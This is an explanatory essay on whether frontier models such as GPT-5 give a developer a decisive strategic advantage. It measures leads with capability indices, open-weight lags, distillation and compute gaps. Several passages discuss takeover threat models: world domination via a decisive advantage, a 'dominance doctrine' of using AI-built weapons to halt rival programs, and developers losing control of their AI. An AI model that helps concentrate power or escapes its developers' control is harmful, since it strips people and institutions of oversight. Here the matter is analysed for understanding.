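# Whether a GPT-5-Level AI System Gives Its Developer a Decisive Advantage, and How Capability Relates to Concentrated Control

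## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Most are large language models, programs that developers first train on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions, write software and carry out longer tasks. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and every few months one of these companies releases a better one.

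A company with a much better model than anyone else's might use it to get so far ahead that no rival, and perhaps no government, could restrain it. In 2023 and 2024 people often expressed this worry in terms of "GPT-5", the expected successor to OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and rivals passed it within months, so the answer to the literal question is no. It is still an open question whether a later model could give its developer a lead that nobody can reverse, and whether the danger would come from the particular company that owns it or from the capability itself.

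### What people expected of GPT-5

OpenAI numbers the generations of its GPT (generative pre-trained transformer) models. It released GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Each generation used far more training compute than the last. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. Each generation also had abilities that its predecessor lacked. GPT-2 could write a passable paragraph, and GPT-4 could pass a bar exam. People who extrapolated from this pattern expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and some expected much more.

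In a pitch deck for investors, which the news site TechCrunch reported in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes this prediction. It also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people do, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027. Aschenbrenner added that a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI began to speed up AI research.

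OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a system that sends easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower model that reasons at length. It became the default in ChatGPT for both free and paying users, replacing five earlier models. A GPT-5-level system is a model about as capable as the system OpenAI released. People who wrote about "GPT-5" in 2023 meant an imagined system, in some cases a much stronger one.

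The best-known public alarm of the period, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), concerned a capability level, meaning what a system can do, regardless of who owns it. The letter appeared eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4 and gathered 31,810 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Their reasons included machine-made propaganda, job losses, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans, all of which apply whichever laboratory trains the system.

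In one sentence of the letter, the signatories also objected to who makes such decisions, which they wrote "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". This objection would apply even if the model were perfectly safe.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The strongest form of the worry is that a developer would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, gave the term its standard definition in *Superintelligence* (2014), as "a level of technological and other advantages" that would enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same definition and counts both states and companies as possible holders.

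A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals and keep that position. Having this advantage is separate from using it. Katja Grace (2014) explains in *Superintelligence 7*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's book, that Bostrom also asked whether a project with such an advantage would form a "singleton", a single global agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

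This is a very high bar, and it changes over time. According to the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also require far more than the power to destroy, perhaps including safety from any future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, calls the lesser power a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A model that helped its owner start a pandemic could give the owner a major strategic advantage without letting them rule anyone.

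A temporary lead in capability is far from a decisive advantage. In release data from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro became the most capable model on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 overtook it sixteen days later. A dominant market position is not enough either, even when it lasts. Google has handled around nine in ten web searches for well over a decade and has grown very rich from them, but it has not overpowered the state. It must still answer to the courts, and in 2024 a US federal court ruled that it had maintained its monopoly illegally.

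Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that there is a capability level at which the first developer to arrive wins, though people who ask what the first GPT-5-level system will do for its owner tend to imagine one. They number the levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and suggest that no single step may be enough, because very advanced AI might not overpower a competitor whose AI is only slightly behind. A larger gap may be needed, such as level 30 against level 15. If that is right, no level is decisive in itself, including GPT-5's, and whether a developer has a decisive advantage depends on its lead, meaning how far it is ahead of the others.

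*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the related argument that the first developer of artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could gain a decisive military advantage, but only under certain conditions. If powerful AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain such an advantage.

### How to measure a lead

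The usual test of a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems scored from 0 to 100%. Epoch AI estimates that models reach the top of a typical benchmark within one to three years, after which it no longer distinguishes good models from better ones. A very hard benchmark doesn't distinguish between weak models either, since they all score close to zero.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by fitting one statistical model to 1,324 scores, which came from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks. The formula is:

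score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is a slope that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A computer finds the combination of capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits the observed scores. This is possible because many AI models have taken several of the same benchmarks. Success on a harder benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of capability.

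The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies this method to a growing set of results, which covered 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. Scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, and a ten-point difference should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index began, a gain of five points was associated with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate.

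A ten-point difference can correspond to a much larger gain on one benchmark than on another. In Epoch AI's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 points) scored 7% on a set of mock competition problems for strong high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's o3-mini (about 140) scored 77% and GPT-5 (150) scored 87%. On the much harder FrontierMath, the same three models scored 1%, 11% and 27% or a little less, depending on how long GPT-5 reasoned.

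Version numbers are also a poor guide to how much scores on the index improve between models. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4 but only 3 points above o3, one of several models OpenAI released in between. GPT-5.5 Pro, whose name suggests half a generation of progress, scored 12 points above GPT-5 in April 2026.

A developer's lead can be measured in points, by how much better its model scores, or in months, by how long a follower would need to match that model. Converting between the two requires knowing how fast the frontier is improving. Epoch AI estimates that the top score rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, excluding reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, it has risen by 14 points a year. A follower improving as fast as the frontier would need fourteen months to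 match a model seven points ahead at the older rate, and six months at the newer one.

If a company stays exactly six months ahead while progress speeds up, its lead in points grows. Ho and colleagues converted a gap in points into time on their own scale. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other and the frontier moved 0.55 units a year, so they estimated that the leading laboratories were probably a few months apart.

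They concede that no single number can capture what a model can do. In their data, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. The more serious limitation for questions of power may be that highly specialized models can get low scores, so a system built only for hacking might look weak on the index. A model also needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score, which can leave out unreleased models that a developer uses internally or shares with a few partners. The scores are also rough estimates. The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from about 121 to 130, so a gap of a point or two between rival models is weak evidence that one is more capable.

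### The four claims behind a decisive advantage

Anyone who argues that a new model will give its developer a decisive strategic advantage has to establish four things.

- The new model is clearly better than anything rivals have. For released models, benchmarks can largely settle this.
- The lead lasts or grows. Followers have cheap ways to catch up. They can start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The main argument on the other side is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research at an increasing pace.
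- The lead converts into power over others. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's guide, pointed out that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a better tool usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, and thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.
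- The developer alone controls the model. Grace notes that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because different parties might control different copies. A government could also take over the project, or the developer could lose control of the AI itself.

The argument works only if all four claims are true. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have about a 24% chance of being true. The 70% is only an illustration, and someone who believes in an intelligence explosion would give some of the claims a far higher probability, because a large enough jump in capability would make a developer much more likely to keep its lead and turn it into power.

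The people whom Amadori and colleagues group under the "dominance doctrine" expect automated research to make a small lead insurmountable. They expect the leader to turn that lead into weapons, then use or threaten force to stop every other AI program. They also assume that the operators of a superintelligent system can keep it under control, and those who fear human extinction disagree.

### This company, or anyone at this level

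People who worry about who owns a very powerful AI system may distrust a particular company because of its leaders, its incentives, or the government it answers to, or they may think anyone with such a system would be dangerous. Imagining a different owner helps distinguish the two concerns. If someone who fears the model at OpenAI would be content to see it at Anthropic or in a government laboratory, the fear is about the company. Someone who would be equally afraid of any owner is worried about the capability level, or about any single owner having so much power. This last concern is about power concentration, a state in which a very small number of people control decisions that many people or institutions used to share.

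The spread of a model affects these worries differently. Once ten companies have equally good models, none of them has a decisive advantage over the others. But the dangers that the signatories of the 2023 letter tied to a capability level remain, and they can now arise at any of the ten companies.

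## How long GPT-4, GPT-5 and their successors stayed ahead

GPT-5 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for two months, until OpenAI's own GPT-5 Pro passed it. Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro passed both. By the first anniversary of GPT-5's release, according to Epoch AI's scores, nine companies besides OpenAI had released a model that outscored it, some by less than a point. Only one other company had outscored GPT-4 a year after its release.

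### Time in first place

GPT-4 topped the index for roughly a year after March 2023, and Epoch AI found in July 2026 that no later model had stayed first for as long. The second-longest run, by the early OpenAI reasoning model o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 in February 2024, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same research. The median stay in first place was about seven weeks.

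These figures count each model separately, so they overstate how often the lead passed between companies. In eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models with a better one. The table below uses Epoch AI's scores and release dates but combines consecutive leading models from the same company.

| Company in first place | From | Model that took the lead | Score | Time in first place |
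|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 352 days |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 | 40 days |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 72 days |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 | 84 days |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 200 days |
| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.6 | 16 days |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 216 days |
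| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 180 days |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | still first on 1 September 2026 |

Between the day GPT-4 lost first place and the arrival of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led for 668 of 831 days, or about 80% of the time. That gives some support to the worry that one company could stay ahead. But frequent releases probably explain part of OpenAI's time in first place. A company that releases a slightly better model every month or two will lead for more days than an equally able company that releases one twice a year. OpenAI's lead was also usually only a few points.

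GPT-4's margin was larger. Before Claude 3 Opus, the best model from any other company in Epoch AI's data was Anthropic's Claude Instant, which scored 121.1 in August 2023. GPT-4 scored five points higher, equal to ten months of progress at the pace of the time (6 points a year). It was also three points above the trend line for the leading models of its era, which put it about six months ahead of the trend.

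The exact day GPT-4 lost the lead is less certain than the table suggests, because Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, far less than the uncertainty in either score. It is safer to say that one rival had matched it after about a year.

### GPT-5's margin

Epoch AI's table from May 2026 gives GPT-5 a score of 150.0. OpenAI's previous flagship, o3, has 147.3, and the best model from another company at the time, xAI's Grok 4, has 147.4. GPT-5 was therefore 2.6 points ahead of its closest rival. With the frontier rising by 14 points a year, the lead in months was:

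2.6 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 2.2 months

The gain over o3 comes to about 2.3 months of progress by the same calculation.

Scores on the index change retroactively because each new benchmark result can alter the estimates for all models. GPT-5's lead looked bigger in Epoch AI's October 2025 table, which has o3 at 144.2 and the strongest rival, an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 146.1. On those figures, GPT-5 was 3.9 points ahead of other companies' models, equivalent to a little over three months of progress, and 5.8 points ahead of o3, equivalent to five months. In both tables, OpenAI's lead over its rivals is less than six months.

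GPT-5 was also almost exactly as good as steady progress would have predicted. The trend line that Epoch AI fitted to the leading reasoning models passes through 150.1 on the day of GPT-5's release. GPT-5 is one of the thirteen models used to fit that line, which explains some of the agreement, but a model far above the trend would still have stood out, as GPT-4 did.

Gemini 3 Pro was the first rival to pass GPT-5. It came out on 18 November 2025, 103 days after GPT-5, and scored 153.5 in the May table. The first open-weight model to pass GPT-5 in that table was Kimi K2.6 (151.6), which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, about eight and a half months after GPT-5. From then on, anyone with enough hardware could run a model of roughly GPT-5's level without asking OpenAI or any other company. The September data would instead make GLM-5.1 the first, because its score rose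 from 149.9 in May to 150.9 and the Chinese company Z.ai released it two weeks before Kimi K2.6.

The order of these models in the May table is probably more reliable than their widely overlapping intervals suggest. The intervals run from 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5, from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6. If the three errors were independent, GPT-5 could easily be the best of the three. But all three intervals reach about three points below the estimate and almost eight above it, which suggests that much of the error is common to all the models. Such an error would move their scores up or down together and hardly affect their order.

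The September data make the comparison easier because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing GPT-5's score at 150, so that score has no interval. Gemini 3 Pro's interval runs from 151.3 to 155.1, entirely above GPT-5, so it was very probably the better model by this measure. Kimi K2.6's interval runs from 149.4 to 152.6, so it may only have matched GPT-5. In July 2026, Moonshot clearly passed GPT-5 with Kimi K3, whose interval starts at 154.7. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision of the index that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

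### A smaller step than forecasters had imagined

GPT-5 disappointed many users and commentators, who had waited more than two years for a bigger jump. Some also missed GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI removed from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched and restored for paying users within days.

The disappointment had a lot to do with the models OpenAI had released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already delivered 21 points of GPT-5's 24-point gain over GPT-4, so anyone who had been using o3 noticed only the last 3. Epoch AI compared the benchmark gains from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with those from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and found dramatic improvements in both cases. Each comparison used benchmarks that people cared about at the time, which is fair to both generations, but the results don't show whether the two steps were equally large.

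Training compute grew far more from GPT-3 to GPT-4 than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Epoch AI estimates 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, and labels the last figure speculative. By these estimates, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much compute as GPT-3, while GPT-5 used only about three times as much as GPT-4. Another increase of the earlier size would have required about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twenty times the estimate for GPT-5.

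Compute alone does not guarantee first place, either. The same table lists Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (also a speculative figure), more than seven times GPT-5's compute, but Grok 4 scored lower.

The fact that GPT-5 lost its lead quickly is therefore weaker evidence about the bigger advance in capability that people imagined in 2023. The much stronger models of late 2026 are a better test of their fears.

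### How far behind open-weight and Chinese models are

Once an open-weight model reaches a given level of capability, no company can keep that level to itself. The time open-weight models take to catch up is therefore a rough limit on how long the leading companies can be the only ones with a released capability.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Its estimate for January to May 2026 was four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

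A lag of four months seems too short for a gap of 8 points, which should take almost seven months to close at 14 points a year. Most of the discrepancy comes from the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they randomly redrew the benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. An open-weight model counted as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. This rule is generous, since a model that is probably a little worse can still pass. When the researchers required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

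The rest of the difference probably arises because the frontier jumps with each release and stays flat in between, and the researchers measured from the end of each flat stretch. On 1 May 2026, for example, the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6 at 151.6, nearly eight points below GPT-5.5 Pro, which is more than six and a half months at the trend rate. But the leading model still scored less than 151.6 on 17 November 2025, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so the lag by actual dates was five and a half months. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored less than two points higher, the relevant date moves to 10 December and the lag falls below five months.

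More seriously, public benchmarks may understate how far open-weight models lag. Epoch AI warns that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions are unpublished, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The gap was smallest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. These estimates are rough, since they rest on only about 110 data points across all 17 benchmarks, but they agree with Epoch AI's warning. The private figure is probably closer to the lag a user would see on an unfamiliar task. The lag in hacking ability is also longer than the four-month average, at six to seven months according to Barry's *Open-weight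 AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

Even for a single model, the date when others caught up depends on how capability is measured. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched it 71 days later, in July. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, used a separate set of benchmarks for each period and scaled the best result in each to 100. On that scale, open models matched GPT-4o only in December 2024, seven months after its release, when DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 against GPT-4o's 95.5.

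Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged US models by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to fourteen months. The longest gap was the first, as no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, fourteen months after its release. At the time of the study, none had passed o3. According to later scores, Kimi K2.5 passed it on 27 January 2026, more than nine months after o3 came out.

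Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months and open-weight models by only three or four, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The averages differ partly because the studies used different rules. The comparison of countries counted two models as equal only if their scores were within one point, which is stricter than the 5% rule. The studies also covered different periods, and some of the best early open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, were American. Comparing the two averages therefore doesn't show how far Chinese developers are behind open-weight developers in general.

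More recent Chinese models have come closer. Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, about four and a half months after the release of GPT-5.4 Pro, the first US model to score at least that high. Still, every model that led the index up to the summer of 2026 came from a US company.

### Looking back and looking ahead

All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. Assessing whether the leader has a decisive advantage requires knowing how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level, because until then the leader has abilities that nobody else has.

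Suppose the leader is g points ahead and has been improving by r points a year, while the follower will improve by s points a year. Then, in years:

- The leader stood at the follower's present level g ÷ r ago.
- The follower will reach the leader's present level in g ÷ s.
- The follower will draw level with the leader itself in g ÷ (s − r), assuming the leader keeps its old pace, and never if s is no larger than r.

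If the leader is 8 points ahead and improving by 14 points a year, the backward lag is about seven months. A follower that also improves by 14 points a year needs another seven months to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader has gained another 8 points. If the follower slows to 8 points a year, it needs a full year to reach that level. At 20 points a year, it gets there in less than five months but takes sixteen months to catch up with the leader, which is still improving.

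Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models using time horizons measured by the independent evaluator METR. It found that open models were about 4.4 months behind, but that their time horizon doubled every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. A lag of 4.4 months at the closed models' pace is 0.8 of a doubling, so the closed models could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. At their faster pace, open models would reach the closed models' current level in about three months and catch up with them in about eleven. This forecast is not reliable, because it assumes that both trends continue unchanged and uses figures from Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI.

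In the September scores, open-weight models took more than nine months to outscore o3 and about eight months each to outscore GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These waits are roughly twice the four-month average, partly because they end only when an open-weight model scores higher than the leader. A company that releases the best model can therefore expect a rival company to match it within weeks or a few months, and freely available models to reach that level within about eight months. Cheaper training and learning from the leader's outputs are among the reasons others catch up, but they do not guarantee that the pace will continue.

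The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a different scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each open-weight model's score. By this method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on the day its weights became public, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on its own release day, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130. After release, the lag of the best open-weight model grows by one day every day until a better one appears, so a developer who quotes the lag at launch is choosing the most favorable figure.

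### The ranking in the second half of 2026

OpenAI lost first place to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5 at 161 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro at 160, so the two companies were about level. The site also reported that Anthropic had last led in 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

OpenAI then retook the lead with GPT-6 Astra. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives it 166 points overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol. When Lee scored mathematics and software engineering separately, Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Software engineering is arguably the more important field for a company that wants AI to speed up its own research.

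Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by 23 October Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Fable 5.1, whose score had risen two points since Lee's comparison. It was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February.

These models are a fairer test of the fears of 2023 than GPT-5 was, because they score about 40 points more than GPT-4. Three companies had models of nearly the same strength in the same month. If greatly surpassing GPT-4 were enough to put one developer out of reach, it should have happened by now.

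Anthropic was ahead again at the start of December, at least on the Progress Index, where Raschka gives Claude Fable 5.2 the highest score of any model, 368, on 3 December 2026. These scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Artificial Analysis had ranked Fable 5.2 first overall on 17 November, ahead of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days before 3 December. The lag had been 64 days when Kimi's weights became public on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, so the Chinese open-weight leader was about three months ahead of the American one.

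Raschka counts from the day a model becomes publicly available, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

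## What closes a lead and what keeps it open

Rivals passed GPT-5 within months partly because they did not have to repeat all the work that led to it. A follower can read published research, hire people from the leading companies and train on their models' answers. But the leaders have more revenue and far more computing power than most followers.

Many arguments for racing ahead in AI assume that a short burst of speed can open a gap that rivals cannot quickly close. Abiri (2025), a law professor, calls this the durable lead assumption in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and rejects it. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the top US model led its closest Chinese rival by 9.3% in January 2024 but by only 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. The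 end date favors Abiri's argument, because DeepSeek had released R1 only weeks earlier and followers were unusually close to the leader.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026) argues that followers narrow the gap only through things that help them more than they help the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A discovery that doubled everyone's efficiency would leave that ratio unchanged.

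### Research, staff and stolen secrets

A published method lets a follower use what worked without repeating the failed experiments behind it. The potential saving is large, because AI companies use most of their compute on experiments and much less on the final training of a model, but the actual saving is smaller. Epoch AI notes that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently cannot just copy the leaders' methods. Even a company that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version.

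The leaders also read what the followers publish. DeepSeek, for example, has published a way to reduce the memory its models need and a cheaper method of training them to reason. Some discoveries save more compute in larger training runs, which favors rich companies.

A developer can block this route by publishing less. Releasing a model's weights is the fullest form of publication, and Abiri reports that developers did this for 65.7% of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) released in 2023, up from 44.4% in 2022. Those figures count small models and frontier models equally, and the companies with the strongest open models can change their minds. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in a 2024 essay, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Alibaba keeps its best models closed and releases weaker ones. Baidu, by contrast, opened its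 ERNIE 4.5 model after DeepSeek's success.

Sometimes a rival can close a lead once it knows that something is possible. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months they had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80.3% on a standard accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, and probably used about half the compute. Several companies also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, and Epoch AI reports a rumor that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the basic technique. A developer can hardly prevent this while selling the product, because the product shows others that the technique works.

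Staff who change employers take know-how with them. Trade secret law and confidentiality agreements can stop them from sharing specific information, but Abiri points out that they are still free to use their general skill and experience, including their sense of which ideas are worth trying. This know-how can also cross borders, since 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China.

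Most of this movement probably doesn't favor poorer companies, though. Junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to US institutions stay there. Some researchers leave rich companies for smaller ones, such as the French developer Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction. The most likely effect is that the leading companies learn from one another.

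Theft could close a lead faster than any of this. Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model without paying to train it. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and outside developers soon built many new models from them. An intruder also stole details of OpenAI's internal work in 2023. Neither case gave a rival a frontier model. Abiri also lists hundreds of thousands of stolen ChatGPT logins, but a login only gives the thief access to one customer's account. Developers can defend against theft with better security, and a thief would fall behind again when the victim released its next model, unless the stolen model helped the thief build a successor.

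### Distillation

To distill a rival's model, a follower sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. Distillation in the original, stricter sense trains the second model to reproduce the probabilities that the first assigns to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). These probabilities contain more information than the text alone, but customers normally see only the text, so a company that distills a competitor's model usually has to train on that.

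Distilling a model doesn't take much text. DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax alone allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. Epoch AI calculates that if each exchange contained 10,000 tokens, MiniMax collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distill R1.

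The results for R1 show which of its abilities carry over to distilled models. DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and tested them on MATH (competition problems), AIME (a harder mathematics contest) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
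| Distilled, small | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model kept most of R1's score on MATH, but on GPQA it kept very little of R1's margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A company that judged distillation by MATH alone would conclude that it could cut the compute needed for initial training by more than 99%, while the GPQA results suggest a several-fold reduction.

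Broader tests also suggest a several-fold saving from distillation. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only part of the method. OpenAI distills its large models into "mini" versions, and people who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5 mini scores 145.6, more than four points below GPT-5. Distilled models like GPT-5 mini tend to do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge.

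Epoch AI concludes that distillation probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If distillation cut the compute a follower needed to a fifth, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would become a twofold one. In its analysis, distillation is the largest advantage followers have over leaders. But imitating a leader's model mainly helps a company catch up and gives it no obvious way to overtake. Much of a model's reasoning ability also comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, so a follower still has to build suitable tasks and pay to train on them. The leader can make distillation harder by watching for customers who collect answers in bulk, or stop it by keeping its best model private.

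### What a compute gap is worth in months

Reaching any fixed level of capability also gets cheaper as algorithms, data and chips improve. Abiri cites an estimate that matching GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, a fall of about 70% a year. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at a reported training cost of $6 million, compared with around $100 million for US competitors, although Abiri adds that DeepSeek's total development costs were probably much higher.

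Researchers disagree about how fast these costs fall. One estimate is threefold a year. The online essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests a far higher rate, and the discussion of it includes estimates of 16 to 26 times a year. They disagree partly about what to count. The high estimates measure the falling cost of a given benchmark score, so they include the effects of distillation and of tuning a model to the test, which calculations based only on initial training leave out. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is more skeptical, arguing that many improvements are optimizations for one particular setup and run into a ceiling.

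The rate matters because it converts a gap in compute into a gap in time. Suppose a follower has k times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of c each year. If the follower's budget stays the same, it can afford to match the leader's present model after

t = ln k ÷ ln c years

A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would take 25 months to catch up if training costs for a given capability fall threefold a year, ten months if they fall 16-fold, and less than seven months if they fall 60-fold. Open-weight models took about eight months to outscore GPT-5, which fits the higher rates much better. This estimate is crude because it ignores the time needed to plan and run the training, and public benchmarks make followers look closer than they are. But it shows why a company with ten times the compute has had a lead of months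 rather than many years.

The delay grows with the logarithm of the compute gap, so a hundredfold advantage gives the leader only twice as much time as a tenfold one. A leader can still pull away if its compute keeps growing and the follower's doesn't. At the 16-fold rate, quadrupling its compute every year would add six months to its lead each year.

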